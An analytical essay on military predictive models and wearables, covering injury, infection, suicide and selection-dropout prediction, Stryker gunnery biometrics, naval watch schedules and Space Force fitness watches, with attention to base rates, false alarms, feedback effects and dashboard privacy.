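Models that draw on a soldier's history have done better. *A machine learning framework to classify musculoskeletal injury risk groups* (Bird, Roach and colleagues, 2024) used data on 3,950 soldiers joining an Army airborne division to predict the first injury in each soldier's medical record within a year. The inputs included sleep, earlier injuries, nicotine use, rank, occupation, gender, race and pain during three movements. The researchers built the models on three quarters of the soldiers and tested them on the rest. The best model was a Cox regression, a decades-old method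 that estimates how each factor raises or lowers the rate of injury. Its AUC was 0.73 for injuries within 30 days and 0.70 within 180 days.

This model was also well calibrated across four equal groups ranked by predicted risk. The published rates imply that 155 of the 247 soldiers in the highest-risk quarter were injured within 180 days, compared with 49 of 247 in the lowest. A physical therapist could reasonably start with the highest-risk quarter. But the test soldiers came from the same division and months as the training soldiers, so the result doesn't show that the model would work at another post.

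*Model for Musculoskeletal Injury Risk Factors Among US Army Basic Combat Trainees* (Foulis, Proctor and colleagues, 2025) draws on far more data about each person. The study followed 2,988 trainees through ten weeks of basic training and the following six weeks. The researchers considered 45 measurements, including blood tests, bone scans, fitness tests and questionnaires about grit and sleep, and kept 27. The AUC was again 0.70. *Machine learning applications in sport* cites AUCs from 0.52 to 0.87 across 11 papers on athletes.

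Foulis and colleagues turned the predicted probabilities into a traffic light. Trainees above 48% are amber and those above 74% are red.

| Colour | Trainees | Injured | Share injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 301 | 253 | 84% |
| Amber | 1,212 | 729 | 60% |
| Green | 1,475 | 505 | 34% |

A red rating is informative, but only 17% of the trainees who got injured had one. The green rating is misleading, because a third of the trainees who received it got injured. The errors also differed by sex, even though the researchers built separate models for women and men. The amber threshold flagged 46% of the women who stayed healthy and 36% of the men who did. Of the women rated green, 53% got injured.

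The article's worked examples also raise a doubt about calibration. In the green example, the model gives a 46% risk of injury for a 20-year-old man with less body fat, denser bones and a longer jump than the average man in the study. Only 40% of all the men got injured, so one would expect his risk to be lower than that. Foulis and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation and say external validation is under way. Another project, *Pre-neuromusculoskeletal injury Risk factor Evaluation and Post-neuromusculoskeletal injury Assessment for Return-to-duty/activity Enhancement*, plans to test a shorter set of measurements on 560 soldiers joining new units at Fort Bragg, and also to report calibration.

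### The false alarms in a battalion

Half of the trainees in Foulis and colleagues' study were injured, partly because the researchers enrolled extra women, who are injured more often than men. In most units, fewer people will get hurt over a comparable period, so a smaller share of alerts will be correct.

In a battalion of 600 with a 10% injury rate, 60 soldiers will get injured. A model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which is better than any of the injury models above, would flag 48 of them. It would also flag 20% of the other 540, which is 108 soldiers. The commander would get a list of 156 names, and 31% of those soldiers would get injured. So would 12 of the 444 soldiers the model did not flag.

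Foulis and colleagues' amber threshold has a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 65%. At those rates, the same battalion would get about 40 true alerts and 190 false ones. This means 17% of the flagged soldiers would be true cases, compared with 65% in the original study.

### Infection and wearables

*Real-time infection prediction with wearable physiological monitoring and AI* (Conroy, Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of illness prediction that the Defense Department funded during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the trial, 9,381 personnel wore Garmin watches, Oura rings or, in most cases, both. The model used measurements taken during sleep, including heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and heart rate variability. It calculated a score from 0 to 100 for each wearer, based on the previous night's values, trends over the past week, and how far the values had moved from the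 wearer's own earlier baseline.

The AUC was 0.82. At a score threshold of 11, the model detected 60% of cases and raised a false alarm for 11% of uninfected people over 14 days. The alert came an average of 2.3 days before the test, though delays in sending data sometimes shortened that lead by a day or two. Of 51 people who caught COVID-19 after the researchers had finished building the model, 29 (57%) crossed the threshold, close to the earlier 60%.

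However, the AUC measures performance on an easier task than the one a unit faces. Conroy and colleagues left out infected people who had no symptoms, which removed 100 of 242 otherwise usable cases. They also left out uninfected people who felt ill around the time of their test. The model therefore had to distinguish people who were sick with COVID-19 from people who felt well, and the researchers did not measure how often an ordinary cold would cause a false positive. Their preliminary analysis suggests that a second vaccine dose raised the score for several days.

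The final data set held 128 infected and 1,415 uninfected people. With those proportions, about a third of alerts would be correct. Infection was rarer in the whole programme, where participants reported 491 cases in 599,174 days of use, or about 1.1% of people in any 14 days. If the same error rates held, 1,000 wearers would produce about 7 true alerts and 109 false ones in a fortnight, so about one alert in 17 would be correct. Conroy and colleagues consider this a small testing burden because fewer than 1% of people would need testing on any day.

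*Prediction of viral symptoms using wearable technology and artificial intelligence* (D'Haese, Finomore and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to predict viral symptoms in health workers. It reports 79% sensitivity and 83% specificity, with 34% of alerts correct. Those figures imply that symptoms followed in about 10% of cases, so the result is close to the battalion example.

A model can perform poorly when the sensor or the population changes. Conroy and colleagues started with a model that Philips had built on hospital patients, but it transferred poorly. The hospitals had measured core temperature, while the ring measured skin temperature. Oxygen saturation was useful in the hospital but had little value when it came from a consumer device. By contrast, the model in *Evaluation of Machine Learning to Detect Influenza Using Wearable Sensor Data*, which also used symptoms, performed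 about equally well in two separate studies, though its accuracy was only moderate. Better sensors do not guarantee accurate predictions either. *Use of artificial intelligence to develop predictive algorithms of cough* combined clinical-grade sensors with daily symptom reports but flagged only 47% of people with COVID-19, along with 28% of people without it.

*Remote early detection of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a wearable-based algorithm*, a randomised trial of 17,825 civilians, compared alerts based on bracelet data and symptoms with alerts based on symptoms alone. The alerts that used bracelet data came significantly earlier. That alone doesn't show the algorithm is better, because an algorithm that triggers more easily also tends to trigger earlier.

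### Suicide risk

The main argument for predicting suicide from records is that soldiers who are considering it often do not say so. *SAFEGUARD* (Nassif, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 95% of suicide attempts were by soldiers who had not reported suicidal thoughts at their health assessment in the previous six months. Many stay silent because they fear for their careers. Army STARRS, a long-running study of suicide among soldiers, therefore combined data from more than 50 Army and defence databases and trained models on the combined data.

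The best-known Army STARRS model predicts suicide in the year after a soldier leaves a psychiatric hospital. *The Army Study to Assess Risk and Resilience in Servicemembers (Army STARRS)* reports that between 2004 and 2009, 68 soldiers died by suicide within a year of leaving the hospital. This is a rate of 264 per 100,000 a year, compared with 18.5 in the Army as a whole. The 5% of hospital stays with the highest predicted risk preceded 53% of these deaths. Researchers call this concentration of risk, and it is an achievement. But the suicide rate in the top 5% was 3,824 per 100,000, so that group included about 26 soldiers for each one who died by suicide within a year.

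A model applied to all soldiers, rather than only to those who had a hospital stay, would raise far more false alarms for each true case. At the Army-wide rate of 18.5 suicides per 100,000 soldiers a year, a battalion of 600 would have one suicide about every nine years. A model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag 120 of its soldiers every year. Among 100,000 soldiers, the model would flag about 15 of those who would die by suicide that year and 19,996 others, so about one flagged soldier in 1,350 would be a true case. Suicide has become more common in the forces since those years, but even at double the rate the figure would be about one in 680. At the original rate, raising the specificity to 99% would bring it to about one in 69.

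Researchers have reached the same conclusion about suicide attempts, which are more frequent. *Assessment of a Risk Index for Suicide Attempts Among US Army Soldiers* studied soldiers who had reported suicidal thoughts at some time in their lives. Of these soldiers, the 5 to 10% at highest predicted risk accounted for 34 to 39% of later attempts. The researchers advise against basing care decisions on the index alone, because few of the soldiers it flags will make an attempt. They also found that machine learning did no better than a simple logistic regression.

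The rate of an outcome also varies by job. According to the counts in *Suicidal Behavior in US Army Special Operations Forces*, about 317 per 100,000 enlisted men in the regular Army attempted suicide each year from 2004 through 2012, compared with about 47 per 100,000 male special operators. A model with the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups would raise nearly seven times as many false alarms per true case among the operators.

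*Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (Kessler, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) later applied the approach in the veterans' health system. Nassif and colleagues report that, with the same number of people flagged, the veterans' version found nearly three times as many of those who later died as did REACH VET, the veterans' department's general suicide-risk programme. This shows that the method can work outside the original data, but not that the Army's own model would work unchanged elsewhere. The Army has since had to update that model.

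*Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Prediction Model* used questionnaires completed before deployment to predict post-traumatic stress disorder afterwards. When the model was tested on soldiers from a different time and place, the third with the highest predicted risk accounted for 62% of the cases, nearly twice the share expected by chance. This is among the better results for any military model, but the other 38% of cases were soldiers outside that third.

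### Who will finish the course

*The keys to success*, a study of Germany's special forces, reports that around 80% of candidates typically drop out of special-forces selection. Predicting that every candidate will fail would therefore be right about four times out of five, so the hard part is identifying those who will pass.

Huijzer, de Jonge and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting special forces dropout via explainable machine learning*, studied 274 Dutch recruits, all men, of whom 196 dropped out. The recruits took tests of strength, speed, endurance and reasoning, and filled in questionnaires on personality and motivation. The researchers compared four kinds of model. The most accurate was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is very hard to interpret. They preferred SIRUS, which was slightly less accurate but produces at most 30 short rules that a recruit or an instructor can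 read and dispute. One rule adjusts the prediction according to whether the recruit ran 2,800 metres in under 650 seconds.

The researchers also wanted a model that stays much the same when the data change a little, because an instructor will not trust a tool that relies on sprinting one year and personality the next. To check this, they refitted SIRUS on many random samples of the recruits. Running time stayed the most important factor, followed by the need to feel connected to others and by skinfold thickness, a measure of body fat. Recruits who ran slower, had more body fat or had a stronger need for connection dropped out more often.

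SIRUS had an AUC of 0.70 in 12-fold cross-validation. Each fold contained only six or seven recruits who graduated, and the study had no later intake on which to test the rules. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, an AUC of 0.70 allows a cut-off with about 65% sensitivity and 65% specificity. Used on these recruits, that cut-off would flag 127 of the 196 dropouts and 27 of the 78 graduates. About 82% of the flagged recruits would be dropouts, but a unit that sent all of them home on the first day would also lose about a third of its future operators.

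Huijzer and colleagues cite a weaker kind of evidence on pilots, though the sample is much larger. They mention a study of 12,924 military pilots among several that linked physical or psychological measures to graduation. They point out that such studies often fit a model to existing data without testing whether it predicts outcomes for new people.

### Matching the response to the alert

The models differ widely in how many people they flag for each true case.

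| Prediction | How common the outcome was | AUC | People flagged per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury in Army trainees, amber or red | 50% | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| Injury in airborne soldiers within 180 days, top quarter | 36% | 0.70 | 1.6 |
| COVID-19 in defence personnel | 1.1% per 14 days | 0.82 | 17 |
| Suicide in the year after psychiatric discharge, top 5% | 0.26% | – | 26 |

The COVID-19 model has the highest AUC in the table, but it flags far more people per case than either injury model because infection was much rarer.

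The right response to an alert depends on that number and on what the response does to the people whom the model got wrong. Let p be the share of flagged people who are true cases. Responding to every alert does more good than harm if

p × benefit to a true case > (1 − p) × harm to a false one

In the battalion of 600, p is 31%, so the benefit must be more than 2.25 times the harm. A check-up easily meets this requirement. If a physical therapist spent half an hour with each of the 156 flagged soldiers and the advice prevented a quarter of the 48 injuries, 78 hours of work would prevent 12 injuries, or one for every six and a half hours. The 108 flagged soldiers who would have stayed healthy anyway would each lose half an hour.

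Removing all 156 soldiers from a course would prevent the injuries that the course would have caused, but 108 soldiers who would have stayed healthy would lose their places, and perhaps a qualification they need for promotion. Many of the other 48 would have had a sprain and finished anyway. The check-up also lets the therapist find out which of the 156 actually have a sore shin, which removing them would not do.

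For suicide, the same reasoning supports offering help but not imposing penalties. Among soldiers discharged from psychiatric hospital, the 5% with the highest predicted risk die by suicide often enough that a programme preventing a fifth of those deaths would save one life for about every 130 soldiers enrolled. This can justify months of personal support. When only one in 1,350 flagged soldiers is a true case, a friendly phone call may still be worth making, but taking away flying status or security clearance would harm more than a thousand people for each one at risk. It would also confirm the fear of being penalised that keeps soldiers from asking for help.

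The Army is now testing ways to help soldiers identified as being at risk. Nassif and colleagues describe trials planned for fiscal years 2026 to 2028. In one, soldiers selected by a model at their annual health assessment are offered a group course in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, an established treatment for suicidal patients. The course is called mental toughness training, and a soldier flagged by mistake gets some training in handling stress and faces little stigma. In another trial, high-risk soldiers get six months of support from a licensed counsellor after they leave a psychiatric hospital.

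Accurately identifying people at high risk doesn't guarantee that the help they get will work. REACH VET identifies high-risk veterans and lets local coordinators choose what to do for them. Evaluations found no significant reduction in suicide deaths. Nassif and colleagues think this may be because the coordinators' responses vary so widely. They also acknowledge that the soldiers at highest risk may not be the ones who benefit most.

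How the military responds to a prediction also affects fairness. The airborne division's model uses gender and race as inputs, and its highest-risk quarter contained more women, more non-white soldiers and more people in support jobs than the lowest. These groups would therefore receive more of any extra physical therapy given to flagged soldiers, but they would lose more places if flagged soldiers were kept off courses, partly because of characteristics they cannot change.

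### How acting on a prediction changes the data

Once leaders act on a model's predictions, its later record no longer shows how accurate it is. Suppose the battalion's physical therapist prevents half of the 48 injuries that would have occurred among the 156 flagged soldiers. Only 24 soldiers now get hurt, so the share of correct alerts appears to drop from 31% to 15%. An auditor could conclude that the model has stopped working and cancel a programme that is succeeding. If analysts retrained the model on these data, it would rate soldiers with those risk factors as fairly safe and stop flagging the people the therapist was protecting.

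Recorded outcomes can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Foulis and colleagues suggest closer injury surveillance for trainees at higher risk. Medics who look harder will find more injuries, and if they recorded 20 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have reported, the share of correct alerts would appear to rise from 31% to 44%. Something similar could have happened in Conroy and colleagues' study, where participants could see their own scores and a worried participant might have got tested sooner. The extreme case is removing people from a course, because a recruit sent home after being predicted to drop out never graduates, so the prediction always comes true. If a unit stopped admitting anyone who took more than 700 seconds to run 2,800 metres, its later data would include no slower runners, and nobody could find out whether some of them would have passed.

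People also change what they report when the answer can hurt them. In Bird and colleagues' Marine study, earlier injury did not significantly predict a new one, although it did in the airborne division. The researchers suspect that some candidates hid old injuries because disclosing them could have led to dismissal. The Dutch recruits had less reason to hide anything, since the researchers in that study told them that taking part would not affect their chances. If the questionnaire counted towards selection, recruits would soon learn to deny needing connection. Predictions might also change what trainees do. *Continuous Measurement of Reconnaissance Marines in Training* reports that most failures among reconnaissance Marines are voluntary. On such courses, a trainee who hears that a model predicts failure might quit earlier.

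A service can avoid some of these problems by running a new model for a few months without showing anyone the scores, then comparing its predictions with what happens. This is hard to defend when the outcome is suicide and the service has help to offer. The Army's current trials address this by randomly assigning soldiers to an intervention or a control group and following both for 12 months. The control group shows what happens to high-risk soldiers without the new programme, and the difference between the groups shows whether the programme helped.

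## Field pilots that link biometrics to unit performance

Commanders want to know whether a tired crew performs worse and whether an extra night's sleep would help. Several services have issued wearables to whole units partly to find out. The pilot that came closest to measuring combat skill took place in the 1st Stryker Brigade Combat Team, 4th Infantry Division, which is based at Fort Carson, Colorado.

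### The Stryker gunnery pilot

A Stryker is an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle with a crew of three: a driver, a gunner and a vehicle commander. Crews work through six gunnery stages, called tables. *A Data-Centric Approach to Increasing Crew Lethality* (Bate, Barangan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Tables I and II cover simulator practice and recognising vehicles and ammunition. The crew fires blanks and lasers on Table III, live ammunition from a standstill on Table IV, and on the move on Tables V and VI. Table VI is the qualifying test. A crew that needs a second attempt can score no more than 700 points, so whether a crew qualifies the first time matters as well as its score.

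Jon Bate, a former battalion commander in the brigade, led the biometric pilot with two colleagues from military medicine. They described it for the Modern War Institute in March 2026. With support from the Defense Health Agency, they collected wearable data from hundreds of soldiers during training and gunnery. The soldiers slept less than matched civilians and got less REM sleep, a stage that supports memory and learning. Their physiological stress rose as live firing approached, while their readiness fell and often recovered only after a long leave.

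The team then compared these data with first-time qualification and score at Table VI. They first used linear regression, which adds up a fixed effect for each factor. Crews with higher HRV were more likely to qualify the first time and tended to score higher, and both relationships were statistically significant. Aggregate sleep measures were not significant once the models included earlier table scores and the number of practice runs.

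The team also used random forests and XGBoost, which can find thresholds and combinations. For example, sleep might matter only below five hours, or only in crews already stressed. In these models, deep sleep, REM sleep and HRV were among the most important predictors of both outcomes. The team reports that adding biometric data "materially improved" accuracy over gunnery data alone.

They argue for acting on these findings because each practice run builds skill but also tires the crew, and leaders cannot easily see when the tiredness starts to outweigh the gain in skill. Biometric data could show which crews would benefit from another run and which need rest. Leaders could then move start times, spread out the training or protect a night's sleep. The data could also help explain a bad result, since a rested crew that shoots badly probably needs instruction, while an exhausted one may need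 sleep.

Moving a start time is a small change and easy to reverse, so even a fairly weak signal could justify it. The authors would leave the decision to the leader. They describe their work as operational analytics rather than a multiyear academic study, but they consider the patterns strong enough to guide how leaders think about readiness.

### How much the gunnery result proves

The published account omits the number of crews, the size of the HRV effect and the models' accuracy on crews held back for testing. Without that last figure, nobody can tell how much of the "materially improved" accuracy comes from overfitting, which Bird and colleagues found in their Marine study. A few hundred soldiers might make up only about a hundred crews, a small sample for such models.

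Bate, Brown and colleagues were also evaluating their own pilot. In *Ivy Raider ‘Moneyball for Gunnery’ Part 2* (2025), they announced a third study using Oura rings and hypothesised that sleep and stress play a critical role in whether a crew qualifies. They do not appear to have published that study or any fuller technical report on the biometric results.

The brigade's earlier work shows that a gunnery forecast can be far off. In 2024 it analysed 126 crews and found that Table III scores predicted first-time qualification. Bate and colleagues estimated that a machine-gun crew with about 800 points on Table III had a 90% chance of qualifying first time, and that grenade-launcher crews needed about 850 points for the same chance. At its February 2025 gunnery, the brigade began requiring crews to score 800 points on Table III before moving on. Of the 164 crews in the data from that gunnery,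 84 (51%) qualified first time.

The comparison is rough because the 2025 data came from a different mix of battalions and the brigade skipped Table IV that year, but 51% is still far below 90%. The rule that crews needed 800 points to continue also made their scores vary less, and Bate and colleagues found that Table III then no longer predicted who would qualify.

Their 2025 analysis also points to other explanations for the HRV result:

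- Crews in companies with two trained master gunners (the Army's gunnery experts) were 26 percentage points more likely to qualify first time than crews in companies with none.
- Crews that practised on the Stryker's built-in simulator were 20 points more likely to qualify first time.
- The model gave a crew a 7% chance if its gunner rated their pride in the job at 0 out of 10, and a 59% chance if the rating was 10.

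In the 2024 data, a survey score for company culture predicted qualification better than Table III did. A well-run company may practise more, have prouder gunners and let its soldiers sleep more. Its crews would then have both higher HRV and better scores, even if rest did nothing for shooting. The biometric models adjusted for earlier scores and practice runs, but the published account does not mention culture, pride or simulator use. Crews in one company also share leaders and a timetable, so a hundred crews from a dozen companies provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated crews would.

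Which HRV figure the team used also matters. Petersen reports a claim by Oura, which sells the rings, that baseline HRV predicted top-quartile gunnery in an armoured unit. Baseline HRV depends partly on fitness, so that result would support choosing fitter gunners or improving their fitness over months, but it would give a platoon sergeant little reason to cancel a particular night's practice run.

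The sleep finding is even weaker. Researchers often measure a factor's importance by shuffling its values among the crews and seeing how much the model's accuracy drops. A large drop shows that the model relied on the factor, but not whether more of it would raise anyone's score. Wearables also measure sleep stages poorly, and they do it partly from the pulse, so "deep sleep" may contain some of the same information as HRV.

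### Does last night's reading predict today's performance?

A sergeant deciding whether to rest a crew needs to know if it will perform worse than usual after a bad night. Barrett, Boberg and colleagues tested a similar question in *Physiologic Predictors of Cognitive Performance Variability in Operational Military Environments*, which studied 49 special operations personnel and Marine close-combat instructors. They matched 2,614 reaction-time tests with wearable data from the night before and compared each person with their own usual level.

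Heart rate variability, heart rate, breathing, temperature, blood oxygen and sleep did not predict how fast or how steady a person's reactions were. For steadiness, the researchers ruled out any effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation, or about 6 milliseconds. They also tried about 18 other ways of constructing the predictors, including averages over several nights, and found no effect.

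In a separate group of 74 service members at the National Training Center, high demand slowed reactions by 4.5% on average and made them 17.5% more variable. Barrett and colleagues think such changes went undetected because of the sensors, since earlier studies that used laboratory equipment found a link between heart rate variability (HRV) and performance.

A reaction-time test is much simpler than gunnery, where three people have to find a target and give the right commands, so this result does not refute the Stryker finding. The two results could both be true if HRV distinguishes better crews from worse ones but not one crew's good days from its bad days. In that case, HRV would be a poor guide to who needs rest on a given night, the main use the Stryker team proposes for it.

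### The trial that would answer the question

A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning platoons to different schedules before Table VI. All the soldiers would wear rings, and the evaluators scoring Table VI would not know which schedule each crew had followed.

| Group | Training schedule | What platoon leaders see |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | As normally planned | No biometric data |
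| Protected sleep | Everyone gets the same protected hours for sleep | No biometric data |
| Data-guided | Leaders adjust practice and rest | Readiness data for each crew |

If the protected-sleep crews outscored the usual-practice crews, the added rest would be worth the lost practice time. To justify buying the rings, the data-guided group would also have to outscore the protected-sleep group, because the brigade could order protected sleep for everyone without them.

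The trial would have to be large. Suppose 51% of crews normally qualify first time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 66%, the Army would need about 165 crews in each group if the crews' results were independent. With four crews to a platoon and a modest correlation (0.1) between their results, it would need about 215 per group, or 645 across the three groups. That is roughly four times the 2025 data set, so several brigades would have to take part, or one brigade would have to repeat the trial over several gunneries.

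*Sleep in the United States Military* explains that such trials are rare because missions come first, schedules keep changing, and units cannot routinely interrupt their duties to collect data. Gunnery is one of the easier activities to study because crews repeat it at least once a year and evaluators already score it.

### What commanders saw in other Army programmes

Optimizing the Human Weapon System (OHWS) is a larger wearables programme that began during the COVID-19 pandemic as a test of screening for infection. According to the U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command's *MOMRP, Army War College Team Up for Wearables Pilot*, service members see their own readings, which also go to medical officers and fitness staff, while company, battalion and brigade commanders get aggregate data.

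The 18th Field Artillery Brigade included soldiers' sleep data in its daily command briefings. In *Operationalizing Sleep Science*, Fyle and Nixon describe how staff uploaded screenshots of the data to Maven, the command platform, and briefed the commander. During a ten-day evaluation, 40 soldiers built up an average sleep debt of 5.7 hours, with individual debts ranging from none to 16.9 hours. The large sleep debt among night-shift soldiers prompted a change in operational planning.

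This is good evidence that wearable data can change a plan. Fyle and Nixon also credit the project with lowering the risk of fatigue-related incidents, but give no incident counts or comparison with a unit that lacked the data. A duty roster would also have shown who worked nights, though not how much sleep they lost.

Other accounts of OHWS also report few measured outcomes. The Army's headquarters for southern Europe and Africa gave out 94 devices for a year-long voluntary pilot. *SETAF-AF integrates human performance science to advance mission* (Baker, 2025) reports that the data indicated weekly unit formations disrupted participants' body clocks. Participants also reported better sleep and less drinking, but the pilot had no comparison group. *The transformative power of wearable health and performance devices* (Smith, 2024) reports that squads whose data showed faster recovery did well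 in an Army competition, but gives no figures. Fit soldiers would also be expected both to recover faster and to compete better.

The Department of Defense's *Use of Fitness Wearables to Measure and Promote Readiness* (2023), a report to Congress, says that leaders used early wearable data to adjust work rhythms and add rest. It also acknowledges that evidence on how well the sensors work is limited and that existing standards may not match combat conditions.

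MASTR-E (Measuring and Advancing Soldier Tactical Readiness and Effectiveness) was a five-year, $100 million science programme. Researchers wanted to link sleep, fitness, attention, personality and other predictors to outcomes such as shooting accuracy, recovery after a march and time to reach an objective. In 2020 they issued wearables to more than 530 soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division for a year-long study (Army Times, 2020). Military Times describes the programme's dashboard as a set of speedometer-like gauges running from dark red to dark green.

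The programme's manager expected the data to help leaders decide whether a squad needed more water, rations or rest, or lighter loads before a march, according to Army Times (2023). Military Times adds that the data could influence which units the Army sends to fight. That decision is much more serious, because an error could send the wrong unit into danger. The report describes what the dashboard measures but does not mention any test of whether commanders who had it made better choices. The Army's dashboards for Holistic Health and Fitness, known as the H2F Management System, were still in "pre-piloting" in September 2026, according to Seck.

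### Naval studies that changed the schedule

Naval researchers have come closer to testing a remedy, because ships run on fixed watch schedules that a captain can change for everyone at once. In *A comparison between the 3/9 and the 5/10 watchbills* (2015), Shattuck, Matsangas and Brown studied 117 members of the reactor department on the aircraft carrier USS Nimitz. The 3/9 schedule, with three hours on watch and nine off, repeats every 12 hours, so sailors can sleep at the same time each day. The 5/10 schedule repeats every 15 hours, so their sleep times change from day to day.

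Sailors on the 5/10 schedule slept about seven hours a day on average, which would look acceptable on a dashboard. But on two days of each three-day cycle, they typically slept about four hours and then stayed awake for 20 hours or more. Their reactions were significantly worse than those of sailors on schedules that fit the body clock. *The Sleep Regularity Index* notes that most naval studies have focused on how long sailors sleep, although the time of day also affects how well they can sleep.

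Sailors on different watch schedules may also do different jobs, which weakens comparisons made on ships. Aboard the destroyer USS Jason Dunham in 2012, sailors working three hours on and nine off (the 3/9) slept more than those working six on and six off, but only 11 sailors worked the six-hour schedule. Skornyakov, Shattuck and colleagues (2017), in *Sleep and performance in simulated Navy watch schedules*, avoided such problems by simulating watch schedules in a laboratory. Participants slept an average of 5.6 hours per watch day and became less alert as the days went on. Their alertness varied more on a schedule of five hours on and 15 off than on the 3/9.

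*The Effects of Individual Characteristics of the Naval Personnel on Sleepiness* describes a Finnish Navy missile patrol boat that ran a rotating schedule for one week and a fixed schedule for another, with mostly the same crew and 16 days in between. Sailors worked 12 hours a day on both. This design suits a single vessel because most of the crew worked both schedules, so differences between people mostly cancel out. The weather or the mission could still differ between the two weeks. An Army brigade could use the same method across two gunneries.

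The US Navy acted on fatigue before it had live data on its crews. In 2017 two destroyers, USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships, and investigators cited fatigue as a factor in both collisions. Task & Purpose reports that in January 2018 the Navy switched to watch rotations based on the body clock. The change did not require readiness scores for individual sailors.

The Navy's wearables programme, Command Readiness, Endurance and Watchstanding (CREW), has moved more slowly. Military Times (2025) reports that it equipped its first sailors in 2021, but that government auditors found two years later that the Navy had still not fully carried out its plan. It also reports that the programme has struggled for funding. In 2024 about 200 sailors on the destroyer USS Curtis Wilbur wore rings and watches that track sleep. According to U.S. Pacific Fleet, data hubs in places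 such as the mess collect the sleep data as sailors walk past and send them to software that plans watch schedules. Marciano (2024) notes that the data can show which sailors are most likely to be fatigued and help forecast how tired a whole department will be. Researchers were still demonstrating the system at the Pentagon in May 2026 (Lamkin, 2026).

### The Space Force and its fitness tests

The Space Force pilot went further than the others by letting wearables replace the usual fitness tests. About 7,500 Guardians (Space Force members) joined the two-year study and wore Garmin watches, nearly 80% of the force according to Stars and Stripes (2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force's New PT Test* reports that they aimed for 600 minutes of exercise a month at a raised heart rate and also had monthly push-up and aerobic fitness checks.

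The Space Force wanted Guardians to exercise steadily rather than cram before fitness tests. In *Optimizing the Human Weapon System*, Myers, of the Air Force Research Laboratory, writes that about three quarters of Guardians reported anxiety before the old tests, and that some dieted, deliberately dehydrated themselves or suddenly exercised much more. Myers also reports that participants' fitness improved modestly compared with that of Airmen who took the traditional test, and that the least fit Guardians gained most.

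The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than most of the Army pilots provide, but the study measured the two groups differently. The watch estimated Guardians' VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise, from heart rate and location. For Airmen, researchers calculated it from their 1.5-mile run times. If the watch's estimates drifted upwards over the year, fitness would appear to improve. People with an unusually low reading also tend to get a higher one next time, and this effect is larger when the measure is noisier. Even a real gain in aerobic fitness would not show that Guardians, many of whom work at desks, do their jobs better.

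Guardians in the follow-up study were due to take one fitness test a year instead of two. In response to a Pentagon-wide order on fitness standards, the Space Force (2026) then announced that every Guardian must take two tests a year from January, whether or not they wear a watch. Their scores go on performance briefs from February. The announcement cites no finding that the wearables had failed.

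More than 7,300 Guardians signed up for the follow-up study, called CFA PRIME, in its first enrolment window. In June 2026, Romero's *Guardian Resilience Teams promote holistic health, culture of fitness* described the study as still under way. The Department of the Air Force's *Space Force Guidance Memorandum (SPFGM) Establishing the Continuous Fitness Assessment* (2026) says the wearable requirements are meant to serve as a combat readiness test once the study is complete. For now, it forbids supervisors to influence anyone's decision to join. If researchers remove a Guardian for not following the study's rules, they do not tell the commander why, and the removal cannot be grounds for administrative action. These protections cover a voluntary study, so the Space Force would need new ones if the wearable became the official test.

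### When a group average stops being anonymous

Most of these programmes protect privacy by giving commanders averages, but in a crew of three the average can reveal a member's exact score. Suppose a Stryker crew's average readiness is 60. The vehicle commander knows their own score is 75, and the driver mentions scoring 70. The three scores must add up to 180, so the gunner's is 35.

Averages for larger groups can also reveal one soldier's score. If a dashboard shows that last night's average was 61 for a platoon of 30, and 62 after someone removes one soldier from the list, that soldier's score was 32. A range also exposes individual readings. Fyle and Nixon's maximum of 16.9 hours of sleep debt is one soldier's reading, and colleagues who know who worked the worst shifts may be able to guess whose. A minimum group size helps, but the software also has to withhold extremes and prevent users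 from comparing two nearly identical groups.

Averaging scores over a larger group hides the individual better but is less useful for deciding who should rest. In a company of 120, a 30-point drop in one soldier's score lowers the average by only a quarter of a point. A sergeant choosing which crew should sit out a practice run needs a figure for each crew. The Stryker team writes that it does not want new forms of individual monitoring, but a crew is so small that a figure for it is very close to individual monitoring.

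Small groups also give the noisiest averages. Garrigan, Suydam and colleagues, in *Agreement and Interchangeability of Nightly Temperature Deviation Metrics*, compared Oura and Garmin readings from 16 OHWS participants over 607 nights. The two brands agreed on average but could differ by about 1.3 °C in either direction on a single night. If the errors are independent, switching brands could shift a three-person crew's average by nearly 0.8 °C on a given night, but a 120-person company's by only about 0.1 °C.

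### Who gets the blame for a low score

A commander who sees that one battalion sleeps less than the others will naturally ask its leader why. Sometimes that is fair, because leaders set the schedule. But a battalion may also sleep less because it has the night mission or many soldiers with new babies. In a unit as small as a three-person crew, attention quickly turns to whoever slept least.

The Stryker team's distinction between poor training and exhaustion could make this worse. People may conclude that a crew lacks skill if it fails with a green score, while a failure with a red score may leave someone having to explain why the crew was so tired, even if the score was wrong or had nothing to do with the missed targets. The team found that soldiers accepted the rings when leaders explained their purpose and treated them as a readiness tool rather than surveillance. Soldiers may stop accepting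 them if low scores start to affect evaluations.

Leaders under pressure can improve a score without improving anyone's sleep. If ten soldiers average 60 and the two most tired, who each score 30, stop syncing their devices, the average rises to 67.5, which moves the group from yellow to green on WHOOP's scale. A dashboard should show how many soldiers' data went into each average, and a commander should ask about a sudden drop in that number before praising a higher score.

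## Algorithms that score personnel records

An officer's evaluations stay on file for an entire career. Boards of senior officers read thousands of these files to decide whom to promote and who gets a command. The American services have begun to use algorithms for some of this reading. The US Army has gone furthest, and in 2023 it used an algorithm to draw up the list of officers who could compete to command a battalion.

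### How AutoCSL screened officers

At the time, the Army chose battalion commanders in two rounds. A board ranked the eligible officers by their files, and those near the top went on to the Command Assessment Program. This programme tested them for five days on fitness, reasoning, writing and speaking, and also collected the views of peers and subordinates. DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations* recounts how a senior personnel official asked whether automation could spare the Army from running two boards on the same people. Major Tom Malejko, a data scientist at Army Human Resources Command, led the work on AutoCSL, which replaced the first round. (CSL stands for centralized selection list.)

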